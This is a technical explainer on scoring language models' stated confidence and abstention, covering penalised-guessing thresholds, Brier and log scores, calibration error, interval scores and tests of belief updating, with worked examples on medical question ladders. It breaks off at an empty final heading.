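Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" cannot. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They want the most widely used tests to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for made-up answers would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

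One solution is to make wrong answers cost enough that guessing pays only above a chosen level of confidence, t. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A system with confidence p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than t(1 − p). Subtracting the shared term −pt from both sides leaves p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t.

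With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 on a rung where confidence is 90%, and 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.0 where it is 50%. The prompt should state the rule, because a system can't respond to a penalty it hasn't been told about.

The table applies the rule to the sore-throat ladder but leaves out the population rate because it needs a range. The confidence figures are the invented ones from the earlier example, with 99% for the bacterium.

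| Question | Best answer | Confidence | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bacterium causes strep throat? | *Streptococcus pyogenes* | 99% | +0.96 | Answer |
| Does the woman with the positive test have it? | Yes | 84% | +0.36 | Answer |
| Does she have it, with no test result? | No | 60% | −0.60 | Decline |
| "My throat hurts. Is it strep?" | No | 90% | +0.60 | Answer |

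The expected score is 1.92 points for a system that makes the better choice each time, 1.32 for one that answers everything, 0.96 for one that refuses every question about a person, and 0 for one that always declines. The best policy is to decline in the middle of this ladder and answer at the bottom, so a tester should not assume that refusing more often at lower levels is always better.

Under this rule, a system that needlessly declines to name the bacterium already gives up 0.96 points. A tester who wants a heavier penalty could deduct a point for declining a settled question, which raises the difference between answering and declining to 1.96. The tester shouldn't apply that penalty to every rung, because it would lower the confidence needed for answering from 75% to 50% and encourage a guess about the untested woman. It does no harm on the top rung, since a system that is 99% sure should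 answer under either rule. The tester should also report the share of top-rung questions that the system declined, so that readers can see these refusals even if the system scores well elsewhere.

Declining gives less information than a percentage, but the tester can recover some of it by changing t. If a system answers at t = 0.75 and declines at t = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, it is behaving as if its confidence were between 75% and 90%. If it also states 98% confidence in the same answer, that figure is inconsistent with its decision to decline at t = 0.9.

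### Do models decline when they should?

Models have done worse at declining to answer than at stating percentages. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and training models to reason made them 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science.

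This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning improves stated confidence, but the two studies used different kinds of question. Yoon and colleagues' questions all had correct answers, so a model only had to judge whether it had found the right one. *AbstentionBench* includes questions that no one could answer as written. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, yet fail to decline. Token probabilities might therefore reveal doubt that is missing from the reply, so testers who can access them have good reason to use them alongside the reply.

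Models can also fail to decline when they don't use extended reasoning. Xue and colleagues switched it off and told the models to reply "undetermined" when the log did not settle the question. In the 203 cases where the log was insufficient, Qwen3-32B gave that reply 7 times and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 21 times. In another experiment, they replaced the decisive entry with the word "withheld", and Qwen declined in only 1 of 160 cases. Qwen answered 69% of questions correctly from complete logs, so it could do the basic task reasonably well.

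In medicine, asking a question is often better than declining to answer. *MediQ* (2024) tests this with a simulated patient and a model playing the doctor. The model starts with only part of the case, and at each turn it either asks the patient a question or gives its final answer. Llama 3 and GPT-4, both leading models at the time, struggled to gather the information they needed.

*ALFA* (2025) divides the doctor's role into three parts: deciding whether to delay answering, writing the question and making the diagnosis. Its experiment allowed up to 15 turns and changed only the model that wrote the questions, which separates poor questions from poor judgement about when to ask. *KnowGuard* (2025) objects that most tests of this kind are multiple-choice, whereas real doctors have no list of options.

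A ladder makes the questions easy to judge, because the tester knows which facts are missing. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, have a model name the missing information and then reread the text to confirm that it is absent. They report that this helps the model judge more accurately whether the text contains enough information.

The threshold rule can include such questions. The tester gives no points for asking, supplies the missing fact, and scores the next answer. With the invented figures used earlier, the rapid test would let the system answer correctly for 86% of women like her, for an expected score of 0.86 − 0.14 × 3 = 0.44. Declining would score 0, so asking for the test raises the expected score by 0.44 points. The tester could deduct 0.05 points per question to discourage questions about facts that barely matter, and the system would still score better on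 average by asking for the test than by declining.

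## How are the reported probabilities scored?

The tester compares the system's reported probabilities with what turned out to be true. Several methods turn this comparison into a number, and they can rank the same two systems differently.

As an example of the scoring, two hypothetical systems, A and B, answer questions about thousands of cases, and each case has a ladder of four rungs. The systems are right equally often, and all the cases on a rung are equally hard.

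| Rung | Success rate of both systems | A's confidence | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most information) | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 (least information) | 30% | 60% | 50% |

A ignores the evidence, while B responds to it but is overconfident on every rung, by 5 points at the top and 20 at the bottom. B's reports are more useful because they separate its strong answers from its weak ones, but the best-known measure of calibration gives A a perfect result and B a poor one.

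### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all answers. A lower score is better. For confidence, the outcome is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. For an event probability, the outcome is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. An answer given with 80% confidence scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong.

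The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened. If the system gives its answer a 0.8 probability of being right, it scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the answer is right and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it is wrong.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it holds. Suppose a system thinks that its answer has a probability p of being correct, but reports q. Its expected Brier score is

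p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the reported probability q, and it is smallest when q = p. For the log score, the derivative of the expected score with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected score is again lowest at q = p.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property, including the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A system that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it reports 70%, but only 0.30 if it reports 100%.

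Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how much the choice between proper and improper scores can matter. They used 16,015 records of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each with forecasts from five runs of a weather model. The runs' forecasts were too similar, so forecasts based on their spread were overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors and checked which factor gave the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, which made the forecasts less certain. Under two improper scores, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which made the already overconfident forecasts almost completely certain.

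The incentive created by a scoring rule matters even if the model has no information about how a tester will score its answers, because developers tune models to do well on published measures. Some also train models directly on a score. Li and colleagues used the log score to train models to predict their own success rates.

B does better than A on both proper scores. The third row shows an honest system, which gives the same answers but reports its true success rate on each rung.

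| System | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.209 | 0.605 |
| Honest system | 0.190 | 0.560 |

The two scores differ most near certainty. For the tired patient whose biopsy makes celiac disease 99.9% likely, reporting 96% adds 0.0015 to the expected Brier score. Reporting 48% when the right figure is 44% adds a similar amount, 0.0016. Under the log score, the expected penalty rises by 0.036 for the first error and only 0.003 for the second.

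Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that explains the difference. Proper scores for a yes-or-no event amount to averages over decision thresholds, like the threshold t that determined when a system should answer or decline. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. The log score therefore suits decisions that require near-certainty, such as whether to rule out a dangerous disease.

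With the logarithmic score, one wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average infinite. A tester can avoid this by treating 100% as 99.5%, but needs to set the cap in advance because it affects the result. The Brier score is the easier default because it needs no cap.

Both scores also work for a list of possible causes. If a system gives the untested woman a 55% chance of a virus, 40% of strep and 5% of something else, and she has a virus, the Brier score is the sum of the three squared errors, 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.365. The log score uses only the 55%, giving 0.60. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so the tester should not compare it with Brier scores for yes-or-no questions.

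### The best attainable score on each rung

The honest system's Brier score is 0.190 even though its probabilities are exactly right, because the best possible expected score for an answer with probability p of being correct is p(1 − p), the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier. If p is 70%, that is 0.21. This alone usually makes scores worse lower down a ladder.

| Rung | Best attainable | A's score | B's score | A's excess | B's excess |
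|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Average | 0.190 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.050 | 0.019 |

The excess is the squared gap between confidence and success rate. B's overconfidence grows from 15 points on the second-lowest rung to 20 points on the bottom one. Its raw score still improves, from 0.273 to 0.250, because its success rate falls from 50% to 30%, which leaves less uncertainty about the outcome.

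In practice, the cases on a rung are rarely equally hard. If half of the cases on the second rung had a success rate of 90% and the other half 50%, the rung's average would still be 70%, but a system that could tell them apart could score 0.17 instead of 0.21. The figure based on the rung's average is only a rough standard, which a very good system can beat. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using the success rate over ten answers for each case and evidence state.

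They also use the name "Brier score" for the squared difference between confidence and that estimated success rate. By their method, A would score about 0.069 and B about 0.038. These figures are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores, which include the much larger uncertainty of single outcomes.

Weather forecasters have a similar problem, since some places and seasons are harder to predict than others. They often use a *skill score*, which is 0 for a simple reference forecast and 1 for perfect foresight. With "always 60%" as the reference, B's skill is (0.240 − 0.209) / 0.240 = 0.13. The honest system gets only 0.21, because perfect foresight isn't attainable. A fairer scale for a ladder runs from 0 for the constant report to 1 for the honest system, which has the best attainable score. B scores about five-eighths on that scale.

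Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are built from a proper score. This is because calculating a skill score involves dividing by a figure that depends on the same outcomes. A tester can avoid this problem by fixing both ends of the scale in advance.

### Murphy's three parts

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts. The tester first groups the answers by stated probability. For group k, let qₖ be the stated probability, sₖ the success rate and wₖ the group's share of all answers, and let s be the overall success rate. Then

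Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − sₖ)² − Σ wₖ(sₖ − s)² + s(1 − s).

The first part is calibration error. The second is *resolution*, which measures how well the reports separate answers with high success rates from answers with low ones. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. The third is the uncertainty that remains for a system that cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. This part depends only on how often the answers are right, so changing the reported confidence cannot reduce it.

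| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.209 |

A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. B has all the resolution available on this ladder, because each of its four reports corresponds to a different success rate. A developer could correct B's reports with a conversion table that turns 95% into 90%, 80% into 70% and so on, but no such table could give A resolution, because A's reports do not show which rung an answer came from.

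Something similar happens with real models. Li and colleagues tried a standard method of rescaling confidence to fit known success rates. For Kimi K2.6 on emergency admissions, rescaling cut their version of the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124. But the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at 69%, because rescaling does not change the order of the reports. (The corresponding figure is 50% for A, which is no better than chance, and 76% for B.)

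### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate after grouping answers by stated confidence. The groups are often ranges such as 80% to 90%. A gives every answer 60% confidence and has a 60% success rate, so its ECE is 0. B's four groups have gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, so its ECE is 0.125. A therefore scores better than B, even though A ignores the evidence.

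ECE can favour a constant report over an honest one. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities lie between one-third and two-thirds. A forecaster who always reports 50% has an ECE close to zero in a large sample. An honest forecaster reports a slightly different probability each time, so every group contains a single event, whose outcome counts as 0 or 1. The gap between report and outcome is then at least one-third in every group, and so is the ECE. Grouping the reports into ranges puts more events in each group, but Hartline, Hu and Wu show that reporting the same average probability for every event still scores at least as well as honest reporting on every calibration measure known before theirs.

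*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) began the systematic study of whether forecasters can improve their calibration scores by misreporting. For a fixed set of answers, Hartline and colleagues offer a measure under which no forecaster can expect to gain by doing so. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, it divides the answers into those with reported probabilities below the cut-off and those above it. It adds up the errors in each group, letting opposite errors cancel, and squares the two totals. The score is the average result over all cut-offs, adjusted for the number of answers.

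This does not change the order of the two systems. With very many answers, A scores 0 on this measure and B scores about 0.013. A's reports are calibrated, so a measure of calibration alone does not penalize them.

Honest reporting is harder to guarantee when the system learns the outcomes during the test. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can then be exactly truthful and also meet the basic requirements for a calibration measure, because a forecaster can use later reports to cancel earlier errors. Testers can prevent this by hiding the outcomes until the test is over.

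Different measures also give conflicting results for real systems. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave two models the notes and photographs of 200 patients, each with one of four blistering diseases of the mouth. For each patient, the models had to divide 100% probability among the four diseases.

| Model | Success rate | Brier score | ECE |
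|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 0.047 | 0.251 |
| Gemini Pro 3 | 86% | 0.056 | 0.083 |

Claude has the better Brier score, but Gemini has the better ECE. If the ECE refers to the chosen diagnosis, most of Claude's error must be underconfidence, because a model that is right 92% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 8 points on average. Claude's Brier score also benefited from its almost perfect separation of the diseases, which ECE does not measure. Reporting only one of these measures would make the comparison misleading.

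### Gaps on each rung

The simplest remedy is to group the answers by rung instead of by stated confidence. For each rung, the tester subtracts the success rate from the average confidence. A's gaps are −30, −10, +10 and +30 points, so A is underconfident with plenty of information and overconfident with little. B's gaps are +5, +10, +15 and +20.

Averaging the signed gaps would again give A a perfect score of zero, so the tester should average their absolute values instead. A then gets 0.20 and B gets 0.125, so B now has the better score.

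Zhang and colleagues use this average for their guessing games and call it *InfoECE*. Their games have different numbers of hints, so they divide each turn's number by the length of the game and group turns that are equally far through. For example, they group the second hint of a four-hint game with the sixth hint of a twelve-hint game. This makes games of different lengths comparable, but the first half of the hints may not contain half of the useful information.

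InfoECE also allows errors to cancel within a rung, as the errors for children and adults cancelled in the sore-throat example. The Brier score penalises such errors.

Squaring the gaps before averaging them has an advantage in small tests. Hartline and colleagues show that if the groups are fixed in advance, as rungs are, a system cannot expect to reduce its squared gaps by misreporting, though it can sometimes reduce unsquared gaps this way. For example, if a rung has only one answer, InfoECE is the improper score described earlier, and a system that is 70% sure can improve its score by reporting 100%.

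### Errors within a ladder

A system can be wrong about how hard a case is overall, or wrong about how much each missing fact matters. Li and colleagues separate the two. For each rung of a ladder, let e be the confidence minus the success rate, and let ē be the average of e over the ladder. Then

average of e² = ē² + average of (e − ē)².

The first term on the right is the error in the ladder's average, and the second is the error within the ladder. The equation holds because each e equals ē plus a deviation. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, 2ē times the deviation, which averages to zero because deviations from an average add up to zero.

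| System | Error in the ladder's average | Error within the ladder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

A's average confidence across the ladder is right, and all of its error comes from ignoring the evidence. B adjusts to missing information fairly well, but most of its error comes from being 12.5 points too confident on average.

The error within the ladder can also be calculated by comparing rungs in pairs. Each pair contributes the squared difference between the change in confidence and the change in success rate from one rung to the other. The error is half the average of these squares over all ordered pairs, including each rung paired with itself, which contributes zero. The error is therefore zero only if confidence changes by exactly as much as the success rate between every two rungs.

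If a system's confidence never changes, the second term, the error within the ladder, equals the variance of the success rates, which is 0.050 in this example. Reporting 40% or 90% every time instead of 60% would change only the first term. A system can reduce the second term only by adjusting its confidence in response to the evidence.

Li and colleagues also prove that the total is at most half of a system's excess log score. In the example, A's total is 0.050 and half its excess is 0.057, while B's total is 0.019 and half its excess is 0.022. Training a model to improve its log score therefore limits both kinds of error, at least for the evidence states in its training.

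### Does confidence move with success?

Some measures for ladders use only the changes in confidence and success rate. Li and colleagues calculate the *change correlation* by taking every pair of evidence states in which one contains more evidence than the other, then correlating the change in confidence with the change in success rate across those pairs. A perfect match gives 1, and no relationship gives 0.

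B scores 1 because its confidence changes by 15 points for every 20-point change in its success rate, and a correlation does not depend on the size or starting point of the changes. A has no score because a correlation is undefined when one of the quantities never varies.

A system can get some credit on this measure just by counting facts. Suppose that on another invented ladder only the last fact matters, so the success rates from top to bottom are 90%, 30%, 30% and 30%. A system that adds 15 points of confidence for each fact, whatever it is, still has a change correlation of 0.45, because rungs that are further apart tend to differ more in both confidence and success. Comparing only neighbouring rungs removes this advantage, since the system's confidence then changes by the same amount every time.

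The same paper also measures the average size of the mismatch between the change in confidence and the change in success, which is 33 points for A and 8 points for B in the main example. This measure has the opposite weakness because it can favour a system whose confidence barely changes when success barely changes either. On emergency admissions, Kimi K2.6's success rate changed by at most 10 points in about three-quarters of the pairs. Its stated percentages had a slightly smaller average mismatch than those of a version Li and colleagues had trained for the task (0.182 against 0.188), but a much lower change correlation (0.25 against 0.47).

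*Kendall's rank correlation*, or tau, uses only the order of the reports. Zhang and colleagues calculate it for each game as

tau = (pairs in which confidence is higher at the later turn − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs.

Pairs with equal confidence count for neither side. A's confidence never changes, so its tau is 0. B's four reports make six pairs, and B is more confident with more information in all six, so its tau is 1, the highest possible, even though it is overconfident on every rung.

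This also happens in real tests. In the city game, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B reason step by step before stating its confidence. Its confidence generally rose as it received more information, giving a tau of 0.79, one of the highest in the study. But that confidence was far too high for a model that was right only 16% of the time, and its InfoECE was 0.65.

Tau doesn't depend on whether the answers are right or how large the changes are, so a system that reported 50%, 51%, 52% and 53% as the hints arrived would also score 1. Tau can penalise a perfect system, because a useful fact should sometimes lower confidence.

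### Scoring a range

The rung that asks for a population rate needs another score, because the system answers with a range. Checking how often the ranges contain the true figure is not enough. A system could reach exactly 90% coverage by answering "0% to 100%" nine times out of ten and giving an obviously wrong range the tenth time.

The *interval score*, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend, combines width and accuracy. For a 90% range, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true figure. Lower is better. If the true share of adults with a sore throat who have strep is 10%:

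| Range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% to 11% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% to 15% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8% to 9% | 1 | 1 | 1 + 20 × 1 = 21 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With a penalty of 20 for each point by which the range misses, the system does best by giving an honest 90% range. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point of width, and it removes 20 points of penalty if the true figure lies above the range. This is worthwhile as long as the system assigns that outcome a probability of more than one in 20. The system should therefore raise the upper end until 5% of its probability lies above the range and, by the same reasoning, lower the bottom end until 5% lies below. For other levels, the penalty is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, which gives 40 for a 95% range.

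Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 simulated predictions, in which each value affected how uncertain the next one was. They compared three ways of choosing 95% ranges, all of which contained the true value about 95% of the time.

| Method | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts correctly to the latest value | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Always gives the same range | 5.45 | 16.09 |
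| Has the smallest average width | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Like System A, the method that always gives the same range is correct at the stated rate but does not use the available information. The third method has the narrowest ranges on average, but it shrinks them to a single point when uncertainty is greatest.

An error of one percentage point matters more for a disease that affects 1% of people than for one that affects 40%. If a ladder covers both, the tester can take the logarithm of every rate before calculating the score, so that errors count in proportion to the rate. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general result that implies the score stays proper after this change. The tester should also choose well-established rates. The strep rate is a poor choice for a strict test because experts' estimates range from 5% to 15%.

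### What to report

The most informative single number is the Brier score's excess over the best attainable score. It should be reported with its split into error in the ladder's average and error within the ladder. Other measures are still needed, because a system can do well on any one of them for bad reasons.

| Number to report | How a system could do well undeservedly | What would reveal it |
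|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each rung | Declining the hard questions | The share of questions declined on each rung |
| Signed gap on each rung, with InfoECE as a summary | Reporting the rung's average success rate for every case | The correlation between confidence and success among cases on the same rung |
| Excess Brier score | Giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence | The success rate |
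| Error within the ladder | Being overconfident by the same amount on every rung | The error in the ladder's average |
| Change correlation between neighbouring rungs | Moving confidence in the right direction by tiny amounts | The error within the ladder |
| Interval score for population rates | Memorising the published rates in the test | Less familiar rates |

When a system reports confidence in its own answers, it can get a perfect Brier score, with no gap on any rung, by naming the wrong city every time and reporting 0% confidence. This doesn't work with event probabilities, because the system's answer can't change whether the patient has strep. That is another reason to ask for event probabilities whenever the question allows it.

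ECE and Kendall's tau are worth adding for comparison with earlier studies, but neither should be used to judge which system is better. System A would have the better ECE, and a system that only counted hints could get a perfect Kendall's tau.

Testers can also game the results by calculating every measure and publicising the one that suits them. Someone who wanted to promote A could truthfully advertise a calibration error of zero. If testers name the main measure before the test and publish each rung's confidence and success rate afterwards, readers can check the ranking themselves.

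## Can a ladder be scored without knowing the answers?

The scores covered so far compare a system's answers with outcomes, success rates or reference probabilities. Sometimes a tester has none of these, for instance because a patient recovered before anyone found out what was wrong. The tester can still use three tests to check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. These tests can reveal errors, but a system that passes them may still be wrong.

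### Checking a probability against its parts

The first test applies the averaging rule, weighted by the system's own estimates of how likely each test result is. For the untested woman with the sore throat, a tester asks five questions in separate conversations. The replies here are invented.

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| What is the probability that she has strep throat? | 55% |
| What is the probability that a rapid test would be positive? | 38% |
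| What is the probability that it would be negative? | 62% |
| Suppose it is positive. What is the probability that she has strep throat? | 84% |
| Suppose it is negative. What is the probability that she has strep throat? | 13% |

The last four replies imply a probability of

0.38 × 84% + 0.62 × 13% = 32% + 8% = 40%,

which is 15 points below the direct answer. The tester needs the system's estimates for the test result to see this, because 55% does lie between 13% and 84%. The check doesn't show which reply is wrong. The 55% may be too high, but the replies would also agree if the system had put the chance of a positive test at 59%.

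In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this check on seven recent models. One question was whether a textile plant would close, given conflicting reports from three news sources. Each source was either careful or careless, and the model had to judge which from the source's past record. For one source, the correct probability of being careful was 26%. The plant had an 11% chance of closing if that source was careful and a 37% chance if it was careless, for a weighted average of 31%.

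For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap between a direct answer and the model's own weighted average was no more than 2 percentage points. For the rest of the analysis, Potash measured the gaps in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to small differences near 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for the least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

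The models did well on simple problems that supplied every number, with average gaps of at most 0.055. The gaps were much larger, up to 0.80 for Haiku, when the evidence used words such as "usually" and the claim depended on several linked facts. Medical notes resemble these harder problems because they rarely state probabilities.

Large gaps also signalled inaccurate answers. In Potash, where the correct probabilities were known, direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with gaps of 0.1 or less. This is partly because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the two disagreed, the direct answer tended to be worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the weighted average was usually worse for Haiku. A tester therefore can't correct every system by always trusting the same figure.

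### Can a tester predict the next change?

The other two tests track a system's probabilities as it receives more facts, starting at the bottom of a ladder. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have a disease. Each of two signs occurs in 70% of the ill patients and 30% of the others, independently within each group. Then 290 patients have both signs, 290 have neither, and 420 have only one.

Three systems each give a probability of disease before seeing either of two signs, after seeing the first, and after seeing both. All three start at 50% and return to 50% when the signs conflict.

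| System | First sign present | Both signs present |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 70% | 84% |
| Over-reacting system | 90% | 99% |
| Slow system | 60% | 80% |

Their replies to absent signs mirror these, so the over-reacting system says 10% if the first sign is absent and 1% if both are.

The second sign agrees with the first in 58% of patients. Among patients with the first sign, the ideal reasoner's next probability therefore averages 0.58 × 84% + 0.42 × 50% = 70%, the same as its probability after the first sign. The over-reacting system's next probability averages 78.4%, so a tester can predict an average fall of 11.6 points from its earlier 90%. The slow system's next probability averages 67.4%, a predictable average rise of 7.4 points from its earlier 60%.

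The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues introduced, measures this predictability. The tester fits the line

change in probability = slope × earlier probability + constant

and reports the slope. The over-reacting system falls by 11.6 points from 90% and rises by 11.6 points from 10%, so its slope is −23.2/80 = −0.29. The slow system's slope is 14.8/20 = +0.74. A positive slope means that beliefs harden, with high probabilities tending to rise further and low ones to fall further. The ideal reasoner's slope is zero.

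### Do the probabilities move too much?

The third test compares the total squared movement of the probabilities with the fall in uncertainty. The two are equal on average for an ideal reasoner. Too much movement suggests over-reaction, and too little suggests under-reaction.

| System | Total squared movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0 |
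| Over-reacting system | 0.232 | 0.139 | +0.093 |
| Slow system | 0.037 | 0.052 | −0.015 |

The over-reacting system has excess movement because it often jumps to 90% or 10% and then has to go back to 50%.

This test overlaps heavily with the previous one, so if both indicate over-reaction, that is mostly the same evidence counted twice. For a single step in which the average change is zero, the excess movement is always −2 times the slope times the variance of the earlier probabilities. For the over-reacting system's second step, that is −2 × (−0.29) × 0.16 = 0.093, which is all of its excess movement.

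Both tests need a representative group of patients. On the tired patient's ladder, where every clue points to celiac disease, an ideal reasoner's total movement is 0.37, but its uncertainty falls by only 0.05. The two amounts match on average only when the tester also includes patients whose clues point the other way, in their true proportions.

A poor starting probability can also cause a failure. If a system starts at 90% for a group in which half the patients are ill, later facts will tend to pull it down, even if it handles each fact correctly. These two tests alone may not show whether a system over-reacts or was overconfident to begin with.

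### Random variation looks like over-reaction

Systems often give slightly different probabilities when a tester repeats a question. Suppose the ideal reasoner's replies vary randomly by 5 points, so that it says 65% or 75% when it should say 70%. Each reply has a separate error, so the noise adds an average of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the squared movement at each step. The average fall in uncertainty stays the same, because the noise affects the starting and ending uncertainty equally.

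Noise also pushes the slope downward, because a reply that is 5 points too high will usually be followed by a lower one. After the first sign, the ideal reasoner's slope would be −0.0025/(0.04 + 0.0025) = −0.06 instead of zero, where 0.04 is the variance of its true probabilities and 0.0025 is the variance of the noise. Both tests would wrongly suggest over-reaction.

Akke and colleagues propose a correction for each test. For the slope, they use the probability from one step earlier:

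corrected slope = covariance(next change, previous probability) / covariance(current probability, previous probability).

Noise in the previous reply affects neither the current reply nor the next change, so it no longer distorts the result. The correction for movement relies on the fact that an error in one reply affects the move into it and the move out of it in opposite directions. It multiplies each pair of consecutive moves, averages the products and multiplies the average by −2. If the result is positive, the correction subtracts it from the excess movement per step.

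They checked both corrections on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noisy replies. Before correction, the agent's slope was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024. After correction, neither differed detectably from zero.

However, the movement correction can hide real over-reaction, because over-reaction also makes consecutive moves reverse. The over-reacting system in the example has no noise, but the correction would cancel all of its excess movement.

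On a ladder, the tester can measure noise more directly by asking each question several times. If the tester calculates movement from single replies, they subtract twice the variance of the repeated replies at each step. Potash used a similar method for the total-probability check, asking some questions in three different wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but the part that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. The persistent part can exceed the average gap because Potash calculated it from squared gaps, which give more weight to large ones. Averaging several replies would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

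The repeated questions need to be in separate conversations. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two small open models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation. They received no new facts, so their probabilities should have stayed the same on average. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the conversation with a few answers the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did extra training to make early probabilities match later ones.

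### Do AI systems harden or over-react?

They seem to do both, in different circumstances. He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting events, judging opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView and predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. With a slope of 0.10, a belief that starts 20 points higher can be expected to gain an extra 2 points with each step of reasoning. Telling the models to question their own views made almost no difference overall.

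On the forecasting questions, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. A system that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The typical score was slightly better than that at a slope of zero and worse at a slope of 0.04. The study did not establish such a link for the paper decisions, possibly because conference decisions are inconsistent.

In this study, GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading each step of reasoning and estimating the probabilities itself. The slopes may therefore partly reflect how the judge responds to one-sided arguments. He and colleagues did not correct for noise, but independent random errors would have lowered the slopes, so such errors can't explain the positive results.

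Akke and colleagues found over-reaction in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the best combination of options in biochemical problems, such as which solvent and temperature to use for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few combinations to try and saw the results. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model considered each option to be part of the best combination.

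After the noise corrections, the slope was negative and there was excess movement in every round. Beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones. Inferring the models' beliefs from the combinations they chose gave the same result. The movement correction tends to hide over-reaction, so it is unlikely to have created this finding.

The models also over-reacted when the researchers replaced the chemical terms with unrelated words, such as types of car and tree. This change left little reason to favour any option at the start, which makes overconfident starting beliefs a less likely explanation for the pattern.

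The studies' results probably differ because the models in the first received no new evidence while they reasoned, whereas those in the second got new results every round. Like the second study, a ladder supplies new facts between answers, so over-reaction is the more obvious risk. A system that reasons at length on each rung could show both problems.

### What the tests can miss

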